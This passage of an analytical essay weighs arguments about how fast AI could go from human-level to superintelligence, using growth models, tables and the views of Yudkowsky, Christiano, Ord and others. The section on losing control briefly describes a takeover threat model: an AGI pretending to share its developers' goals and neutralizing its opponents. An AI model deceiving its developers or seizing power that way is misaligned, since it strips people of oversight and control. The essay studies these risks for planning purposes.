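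Early work also has to outlast the people who do it, since a researcher who is 25 in 2026 would be 125 in 2126. The table gives a rough judgement of which work needs a system design and which would still be useful after a century.

| Work | Does it need the design? | Would work done in 2026 still help in 2126? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure analysis of one system | Yes | Very little |
| Training researchers | Partly | Only if they train successors |
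| Laws, treaties and agencies | Mostly not | Yes, if governments maintain them |
| Measurement | Tests do, long-run records do not | The records would, but most tests would not |
| Basic theory | Only its general features | Yes, if AI still has those features |

If Hanson's date of roughly 2150 is right, the last column is a good reason not to train thousands of specialists now. If superintelligence is 30 to 50 years away, as in the aliens' email, someone trained today could still be working when it arrives. Long-run records are worth starting in either case, because nobody can go back and collect them later. Hanson's study of automation was possible only because people had been rating American jobs for twenty years.

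### Whether anyone can estimate the lead time

Russell says nobody can know in advance how long a solution will take. That is a reason to start now only if work done now shortens the work that remains. Without that condition, the same reasoning would justify starting immediately on every distant danger. People in 1500 didn't know how long it would take to bring nuclear weapons under control, but starting then would not have brought a solution any closer.

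There is some evidence that AI safety research has moved beyond speculation to practical work. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd reports a growing number of concrete projects, such as better tests for misaligned behaviour, and says that engineering and operations are fast becoming the bottleneck. These projects study present systems, though, and their results may not carry over if superintelligence works very differently.

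We can roughly estimate parts of the lead time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, twenty-five years after the first bomb, even though governments knew exactly what kind of weapon they were dealing with. A treaty on superintelligence might take less time or fail altogether, but allowing only ten years for one would be optimistic. Even preparation that is useful in every scenario may take more than a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends such work, including evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research, but warns that many of its proposed preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some laboratory leaders forecast.

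The time needed to find a technical solution is much harder to estimate. Researchers may find that the problem is easy, or that their best idea fails and they have to start again. Better AI may also speed up later safety research, although *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal model of the choice, notes that waiting for better AI leaves people unprotected against earlier hazards. The surest way to learn how hard the problem is would be for some people to try to solve it. Hanson already accepts having ten to a hundred people who keep asking whether it is time to start, and they could hardly answer without estimating how long a solution would take.

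Russell has since become more worried about timing. After a March 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, he told TIME that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

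## The case for a fast takeoff

How long people have between AGI and superintelligence depends mainly on how AGI affects AI research. In 1965, Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

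Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some other input slows the work. Good was also describing what happens after a takeoff, since his machine is superintelligent by definition. A fast passage from AGI to superintelligence requires the self-improvement loop to start when AI is only about as good as human researchers.

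### Yudkowsky's critical level

Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed with Hanson on a blog in 2008. According to Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expected extra computing power and the AI's own abilities to take human-like AI to superintelligence in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a critical level for AI. Below that level, an advance brings only modest benefits, but a tiny improvement that lifts an AI above it starts a loop of self-improvement that runs until it meets some physical limit. This resembles a nuclear chain reaction. In a small lump of uranium, each splitting atom sets off fewer than one further split on average, and the reaction dies out. Above the critical mass, each sets off more than one, so the reaction grows.

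Yudkowsky also expects AI below the critical level to have little effect on the world. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It is the subject of a paper in a minor journal in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate never changes, so anyone who later found the right measure could draw a smooth line through the whole history.

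Yudkowsky doubts that even the underlying progress would be smooth. He argues that the Wright brothers built the first plane that flew, not one with four times the wingspan of the last plane that failed, and that no slightly worse atomic bomb came before the first one. He expects the first transformative AI to come from someone who discovers how to make machines truly intelligent, rather than from a larger version of an existing model.

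His main example is human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first made little difference, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Alexander compares the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans with the 500 million years of animal evolution, and the same share of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year. He admits the comparison is forced. Christiano objects that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, whereas companies select AI for usefulness and would be unlikely to miss such a large gain. This objection persuaded Alexander to give the example little weight.

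Yudkowsky has another argument for a fast takeoff, based on the speed of thought rather than evolution. Engineers used to double the number of transistors on a chip about every eighteen months, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected that pace to continue even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky questions this because the eighteen months reflected how fast people think, and a mind running a million times faster than a human brain could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Alexander adds that chips wouldn't improve a million times faster, because other inputs would become the limit.

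An AI might also speed up by moving to a bigger computer. AlphaGo used about half a petaflop of computing power in its championship match, while the fastest supercomputer of 2016 had almost 100. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes someone moving a human-level AI from a computer like AlphaGo's to that supercomputer. The AI would have the same thoughts 200 times faster. If it had matched Einstein's rate of one revolutionary idea every five years, it would now have one about every nine days. But this works only if the developers have been using a small fraction of the computing power that exists. Companies that already train AI in the largest data centres have much less room for such a jump.

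### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Yudkowsky's picture now looks dated to many AI safety researchers because language models have improved step by step, in public, and with enormous amounts of computing power. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, restated the case for a sudden takeoff from a different kind of AI. He believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that someone will eventually find a learning algorithm that can.

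He takes the human brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. In his view the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across a hundred million similar units, and its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. Nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but humans have used it, unmodified, to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

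Byrnes argues that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early, but it doesn't take them beyond what people already know. A brain-like algorithm would have to work things out for itself, so it wouldn't seem useful until it could do that well, and by then it would be nearly finished. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from scratch. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond that.

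Byrnes guesses that going from the new kind of AI's first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. Some people who expect language models to reach superintelligence also foresee a takeoff of months, but they think it will take millions of person-years of research. Byrnes's takeoff doesn't need AI to do any of the research, and self-improvement would make it even shorter. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such a system. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and a government that monitored every large data centre might still fail to detect it.

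Critics reply that a cruder version of the algorithm should come first, and that people would run it on a huge cluster, perhaps combined with a language model, well over a year before it could run on a gaming card. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, but these are weak precedents because nobody had spent billions looking for either.

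If he is right, though, a 100-year horizon is hard to defend. His view is close to the single-discovery scenario that Hanson conceded would be worrying. The discovery could come in any year, so a decade of slow progress in language models would not show that superintelligence was far away.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Another argument for a fast takeoff does not depend on finding a missing algorithm. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all the research that people at AI companies do now, while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. All further progress would have to come from software improvements, such as better architectures, training methods and data.

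The number of researchers would still jump. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that had just finished training could use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate the number at probably hundreds of thousands in 2025, and at many millions within a few years. They also estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that the extra researchers might cut this to a month or two. But the first such systems could be very inefficient. If one needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts, until better software made them more efficient.

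Whether progress would go on accelerating after that jump is a separate question. Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and Ord explains how others have applied it to AI:

*Ȧ* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

- *A* is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software.
- *Ȧ* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.
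- *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.8, twice as many researchers get about 1.74 times as much done.
- *β*, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find once people have taken the easy ones.

With a fixed number of human researchers, *L* is constant and *A* grows more slowly than an exponential, because *β* holds it back. If AI does the research, the amount of labour is the computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency *A*, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting *L* = *CA* into the equation gives

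*Ȧ* = *kA*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

where *k* = *δC*^*λ* stays constant as long as nobody adds chips. The exponent *r* is the feedback strength: when *A* rises by 1 per cent, the speed of progress rises by about *r* per cent.

If *r* is below 1, *A* keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. If *r* is exactly 1, *A* grows exponentially. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the formula makes *A* infinite at a finite date. For *r* to be above 1, *λ* must be larger than *β*, which means the extra AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

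The timing follows from the growth rate *g*, which is *Ȧ*/*A* = *kA*^(*r*−1). It changes at a speed of (*r* − 1)*g*², and solving for *g* gives

*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ / (1 − (*r* − 1)*g*₀*t*)

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start and *t* is the number of years since then. If *r* is above 1, the bottom of the fraction reaches zero after 1/((*r* − 1)*g*₀) years.

Suppose *g*₀ is 1.1 a year, enough to triple *A* in a year if it stayed constant. With *r* = 1.2, *A* reaches the asymptote after about 4.5 years, and with *r* = 1.5, after about 1.8 years. With *r* = 0.8 there is no asymptote, and after five years the growth rate has fallen to about 0.52 a year, equivalent to an annual increase of roughly 69 per cent. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

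| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 18 | Past the asymptote |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 220 | |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 40,000 | |
| 5 | 41 | 245 | Past the asymptote | |

After one year, the first three columns would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements, but by the fourth year the gap between them is enormous.

The starting speed matters as much as *r*. If full automation had already cut the doubling time to one month, *g*₀ would be about 8.3 per year, and the asymptote would come after about seven months with *r* = 1.2 and about three months with *r* = 1.5.

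Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in literal infinity. Bacteria in a dish grow exponentially only until they run out of food, but an exponential still describes their early growth well. Likewise, a curve that heads for an asymptote could describe AI well for a while, until some limit takes effect.

### How strong the feedback might be

Eth and Davidson illustrate the same contest with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

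To find out which case is more realistic, they use estimates of how much harder software becomes to improve. They measure this by how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. They also call this number *r*, but it differs from the exponent above, so it is called *s* here. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*s*) times as much work as the one before. The exponent *r* is above 1 exactly when *s* is, and if doubling the number of researchers exactly doubles the work done, *r* = 2 − 1/*s*.

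The estimates of *s* come from Epoch, a research group that measures AI progress. The other columns convert them, again starting from a rate of tripling each year.

| Field | *s* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Exponent *r* | Years to the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 0.75 | Never |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 times | 1.09 | 10 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.6 times | 1.29 | 3.2 |
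| Learning Atari-style games from less data | 1.6 | 1.5 times | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 1.2 times | 1.71 | 1.3 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and report that a preliminary analysis by Epoch found *s* to be at least as high for language models. Four of the five central estimates favour an explosion. But the range for computer vision alone runs from 0.8 to 2.4, or from progress that fizzles out to progress that reaches an asymptote in about a year and a half. Epoch used the number of researchers in the field to represent research effort, which ignores changes in how good they were. It also measured how efficiently people could train a vision system, while the argument about AI researchers depends partly on how efficiently a finished system runs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise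 finds that estimates for several kinds of AI fall on both sides of 1 and depend on very imperfect data.

Software could improve quickly even in a fizzle. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. If *s* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes the software about thirty times as efficient in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is very roughly how much the best AI systems improve in a year now, including the gains from new chips and extra spending. If *s* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would take less than three months.

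The explosion would stop when the software reached its limits, and nobody knows where they are. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) interviewed people about how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and called the estimates especially speculative. A later defence of the paper against one critic included the concession that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. Widening the range at the low end would also make an early stop more likely.

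More basically, the model leaves out gains in intelligence. *A* measures efficiency, so doubling it doubles the number of AI researchers without making them any cleverer. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that AI might rapidly improve at the narrow tasks that make AI software efficient without improving as fast at everything else. Superintelligence requires gains in essentially all cognitive work, and an asymptote in efficiency doesn't guarantee them.

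### Ord's correction

The growth equation treats progress as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can take over the research. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and shows that an asymptote is much harder to reach once the model includes it.

He begins with the equation itself. Under *Ȧ* = *kA*^*r*, any growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote, but this is true only because the equation uses a power of *A*. Consider instead

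*Ȧ* = *A* log *A*

The growth rate is now log *A*, which rises without limit as *A* rises, so *A* eventually grows faster than any exponential. The solution is *A*(*t*) = *A*₀^(*e*^*t*), which is finite at every date. If *A* starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and a 21-digit number after three.

To check any such rule, write it as *Ȧ* = *f*(*A*) and add up the time *A* spends at each level on the way to infinity:

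time to infinity = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ upwards

The total is finite for *f*(*A*) = *A*², which gives an asymptote, but infinite for *A* log *A*. Ord thinks the *A* log *A* rule is plausible if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of its number of colleagues. But the range of rules between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and he would consider that range little more than a footnote on its own.

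*A* can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time, the length of each round, can shrink toward zero. Suppose every round takes a month. Only twelve rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* is still finite at the end of the year, however much each round adds. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as a day. With such a minimum, a rule that produces an asymptote in continuous time instead produces growth that is faster than exponential but always finite.

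Ord proves that an asymptote requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period, and that *A* grows without bound. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total is infinite, and there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If round *n* lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total is finite, and adding just 1/*n* to *A* in each round is enough to produce an asymptote. That total is about a hundred years, however, so a process heading for an asymptote can still take a century to reach it.

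An example in the *Superintelligence FAQ* shows how much depends on the intervals. An AI starts on 1 January making forty breakthroughs a year, or one every 9.125 days, and each breakthrough makes it faster. If every interval is 10 per cent shorter than the last, the time for all of them is

9.125 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9.125 / 0.1 = 91.25 days

The intervals shrink towards zero, so infinitely many breakthroughs occur by about day 91, at the start of April. (The FAQ describes a 10 per cent gain in speed, which would shorten each interval by about 9 per cent and move the date to day 100.) The FAQ calls this process exponential, but exponential growth does not reach infinity in a finite time.

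If the interval stays at 9.125 days and each breakthrough makes the AI 10 per cent more capable, the AI is about 45 times as capable after one year and 2,000 times after two. That is very fast, but the breakthroughs don't converge on day 91 or any other day. If the intervals instead shrink to a minimum of one day, the AI reaches that minimum after about 81 days and makes around 300 breakthroughs in the first year instead of 40.

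Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to shrink arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Eth and Davidson recognize that retraining could take months and suggest that better algorithms could keep shortening it. Ord accepts that this could speed up the loop for a while, but expects generation times to reach a minimum.

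He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards machine timescales and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. It levels off when AI approaches some limit on intelligence, hardware or data.

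This also makes an explosion harder to recognize. Ord shows that if AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would never produce an asymptote, though many people would assume that one was coming. An asymptote's existence depends on the whole future course of the process, so measurements over a short period can't establish whether there is one. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

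A takeoff can be too fast for institutions even without an asymptote, so Ord's result is much less comforting for planners than it may sound. If each round of improvement took a month and doubled the efficiency of AI software, a year would bring a 4,096-fold gain. Ord gives the example of a simple tenfold speed-up of research, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged but delivers a decade of human progress every year. If people working without AI would need thirty years to get from AGI to superintelligence, the speed-up would cut that to three.

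## The case for a gradual takeoff

People who reject a sudden takeoff make two different claims. Christiano thinks AI will transform the economy before AGI arrives, so the upheaval will start earlier than it would in a sudden takeoff. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change the world over decades, because people and institutions need that long to adopt it. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world grows. Christiano expects the impact to keep up with the improvement, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to lag far behind, and only a lag would give planners more time.

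### Slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* has two premises. A worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will build it first. And a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. If both are true, the world will already have changed enormously by the time AGI appears. Christiano thinks most technologies developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

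Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. In a September 2021 debate, he and Yudkowsky discussed a point at which AI doubles the speed of AI research as a whole. Christiano said the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He argued that if some later system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and the explosion would have started with that earlier system.

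He also argues that competition removes the easy gains. He attributes AlphaGo's sudden lead to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had built the best systems. He doubts that anyone could repeat this with AGI, because he expects companies to be spending trillions of dollars on AI research and hardware by then. In 2021 he estimated annual spending at about $10 billion for AI research and $100 billion for hardware research. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending to date were only $100 billion and companies then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

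This argument does not support waiting. Christiano's illustrative intervals of six months, three months, six weeks and so on add up to one year, so even the gradual path could go from doubled research speed to an explosion in about that time. A planner who agrees with Christiano should also expect AI to cause trouble well before the explosion.

### What a four-year doubling means

Christiano's test, a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, is easier to judge as a rate of growth. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, then

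doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years.

| Output doubles in | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

To pass the test, the world economy would have to spend four years growing about six times as fast as it does now before it started to double annually. Christiano expected AI that raises growth to about 50 per cent to arrive years, not months or decades, before AI that raises it to 100 per cent.

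AI could improve steadily and still fail this test. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI might remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it dominates everything. In the simplest model, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output grows by the same factor every year. The table below assumes that human output grows by 3 per cent a year.

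| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of world output in the four years before | Passes Christiano's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.1 times | Yes |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2 times | Yes |
| 4 | 49% | 1.7 times | No |
| 5 | 32% | 1.5 times | No |

AI output grows at a constant rate in every row, without any jump, but the verdict changes once output slightly more than triples each year.

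In a comment under the post, evidently his own, Christiano raised his probability of failing the test from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Almost all of that was for cases close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10 per cent to a very abrupt jump. He thought the simple model exaggerates the speed because people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which makes AI's contribution visible earlier. Another participant thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

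### Earlier doublings of the world economy

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies a general form of the test to history. Whenever world output doubled in some number of years, had it already doubled within a period at most four times as long? The Industrial Revolution passes, and the search found only two apparent exceptions:

- Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand years.
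- Output doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

The older exception is less certain because the records are sparse. At the growth rate just before it, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

The pattern has therefore held for about five thousand years, which supports Christiano. But the older exception coincides with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, which is one of the few past changes big enough to compare with AGI. If only the largest transitions break the pattern, its success in ordinary times is weak evidence about AGI. The early farmers also had thousands of years to adjust, so a takeoff that is "fast" by this test may still be extremely slow in calendar time.

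### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, but argues that its effects can be much smaller. An hour before physicists in Chicago had the first critical nuclear pile, they had one that was almost critical, and it produced hardly any power. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. He thinks self-improvement has the same kind of threshold, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

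He also expects regulation to keep AI's effects from showing up in economic output figures. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He thinks economic growth will probably stay near its usual rate until AI kills everyone. Christiano replied that some governments might refuse to let AI build factories, robots, solar panels and data centres, but that it was unlikely they all would.

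Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff becomes very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day start. By then AI might be far better at that research than any test had shown. A gradual takeoff therefore depends partly on companies using each improvement as soon as they have it.

Yudkowsky also objects that the world can spend a lot on AI without anyone spending on the right kind. The Wright brothers succeeded with a tiny fraction of what the world was spending on better ways to travel. Likewise, somebody could spend a billion dollars on the design that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. This would be a serious problem for Christiano's argument from competition if Byrnes is right about a missing brain-like algorithm. The argument is much stronger if AGI instead develops from language models, in which every large AI company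 already invests.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to name an event that would test their views before the world had changed beyond recognition. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result, which Willison (2025) called notable in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model worked under the same time limits as the contestants, without tools or internet access. According to a comment under the bet, Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

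Yudkowsky earns one "bit" of credit under the terms of the bet, because he had considered the result twice as likely as Christiano had. Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, since it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the steady scaling of models. But he also said that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. That caution seems right, because the medal's early arrival is evidence about when advances will come, but steady progress can also produce a result earlier than he expected.

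### Losing control before output rises

Kokotajlo objects that world output, which Christiano's test measures, responds to AI too late. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that planners should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. A new AI product might take years to spread widely enough to raise world output. But an AGI that pretended to share its developers' goals would only have to neutralize its opponents, which could take much less time. People might therefore lose control while the economy was still growing at 3 per cent.

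Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. Yet world output was still roughly on its old trend. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth only really picked up around 1850. When a commenter objected that growth was already high by historical standards, Kokotajlo answered that he had chosen 1700 because output first seemed to be taking off then, and that the point of no return had already passed.

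The example shows that power can shift long before output does. But that shift took Europeans two centuries, and they were conquering other people, not losing control of their own technology. Christiano remained unconvinced. Kokotajlo says Christiano thinks companies will be able to develop and sell AI products so quickly that AI will speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appear.

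Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, such as whether anyone gets a warning and whether several groups have comparable power. Christiano's test could work well for classifying a takeoff afterwards, but a planner who waited for a four-year doubling before preparing might not start until after the point of no return.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025 as an alternative to thinking of AI as a potential superintelligence. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Because they reject fast takeoff outright, they didn't try to describe the world beyond their own scenario. They say they wrote the essay to state a worldview, not to answer every objection to it.

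Some proponents of a gradual takeoff expect slow change mainly because a better AI method has no effect on the world by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to change how they work. Electricity is the classic example. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors.

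Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in the AI Futures Project's critical reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, say that organizations in many fields still rarely use even moderately complex machine learning, and that adoption there lags decades behind invention. One reason is that nobody can foresee every situation in which a complex model will have to work. The medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of AI adoption is already tightly limited wherever mistakes have serious consequences, often because regulators enforce the limits.

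In slides based on the essay, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He still sees work to do on catastrophic risks, though he says we are on track, and he advises governments to make society more resilient and to help AI spread.

Since then, the authors have published a guide to the thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They admit that their worldview is almost tautological, but say they state it because the superintelligence worldview is so different and can seem just as self-evident to the people who hold it. They noticed a surge of interest after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. They wrote that readers won over by this disappointment might not quite have understood the thesis. The thesis is about how society absorbs AI, so one underwhelming model does little to confirm it. They say it would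 hold even if AI began to improve itself.

The thesis is hard to test because it is almost true by definition, but "over decades" is a testable prediction. The evidence for it comes mainly from hospitals, courts and factories, however, and a takeoff doesn't depend on any of them adopting AI. An AI company can use its own AI for research as soon as it works, without a regulator's approval, and its staff are among the people quickest to adopt new software. AI could therefore become superintelligent while hospitals were still testing a much older version.

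In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado doubts that AI will have much effect on the economy. A commenter in an online discussion of the piece points out that his doubts count against a gradual takeoff with large economic effects, but not against one in which AI steadily improves with little effect on the economy. Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions adopt technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring because it holds AI back, but it alarms Yudkowsky because he expects institutions to still be catching up when a superintelligence no longer needs their permission.

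### When AI researchers run short of everything else

To show that a takeoff inside an AI company would also be slow, gradualists need something that limits research itself. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 1,000 clusters of chips, and each researcher needs one cluster to run experiments. AI then adds the equivalent of 99,000 more researchers. The company has a hundred times as much labour, but it can still run only 1,000 experiments at once. If research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportion, the scarcer one sets the pace:

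speed of progress = the smaller of *L* and *C*

Here *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power, both as multiples of their starting levels. With *L* = 100 and *C* = 1, the speed stays at 1. Data can also be the scarce input, as can human judgement, for example if a senior scientist has to approve every large training run.

Most research is less rigid, because some of the work needs no chips. Take a project that lasts ten weeks:

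| Stage | Before | AI speeds up thinking and programming 100 times | AI also takes over the judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and programming | 6 weeks | 0.06 weeks | 0.06 weeks |
| Running experiments | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| People judging the results | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 0.02 weeks |
| Total | 10 weeks | 4.06 weeks | 2.08 weeks |
| Speed compared with before | 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

In the middle column, AI does most of the original work a hundred times faster, but the whole project goes only two and a half times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take four weeks. The steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole project can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

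Ege Erdil, who studied the economics of AI at Epoch, doubts that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, because he thinks research needs computing power for experiments and more labour can't easily replace it. In the past, AI companies added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them improved the software. In Eth and Davidson's scenario only labour grows, so estimates of feedback strength based on that period could be much too high. In the growth equation, a bottleneck lowers *λ*, the return on extra labour, and if *λ* falls below *β*, an explosion that has already started will fade.

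Erdil thinks AI could eventually make the whole economy grow much faster, but that this requires more chips, data, energy and factories as well as better software. This is one reason his dates are later than those of people who expect a software explosion.

### Ways round a shortage

A company short of chips can run smaller experiments, abandon the failures sooner and think harder about which ones are worth running. A hundred thousand AI researchers could think at length about each experiment. Better software also reduces the computation many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. But some methods work in a small model and fail in a large one, and testing them at full size may occupy a whole data centre for weeks.

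Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportion, and higher values mean that extra labour can make up for more of the missing computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally at the start, a standard formula gives

speed of progress = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

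This becomes the smaller of *L* and *C* when *σ* = 0, and the square root of *L* × *C* when *σ* = 1. The table shows the speed of research as a multiple of its starting level, with computing power held fixed.

| Elasticity *σ* | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
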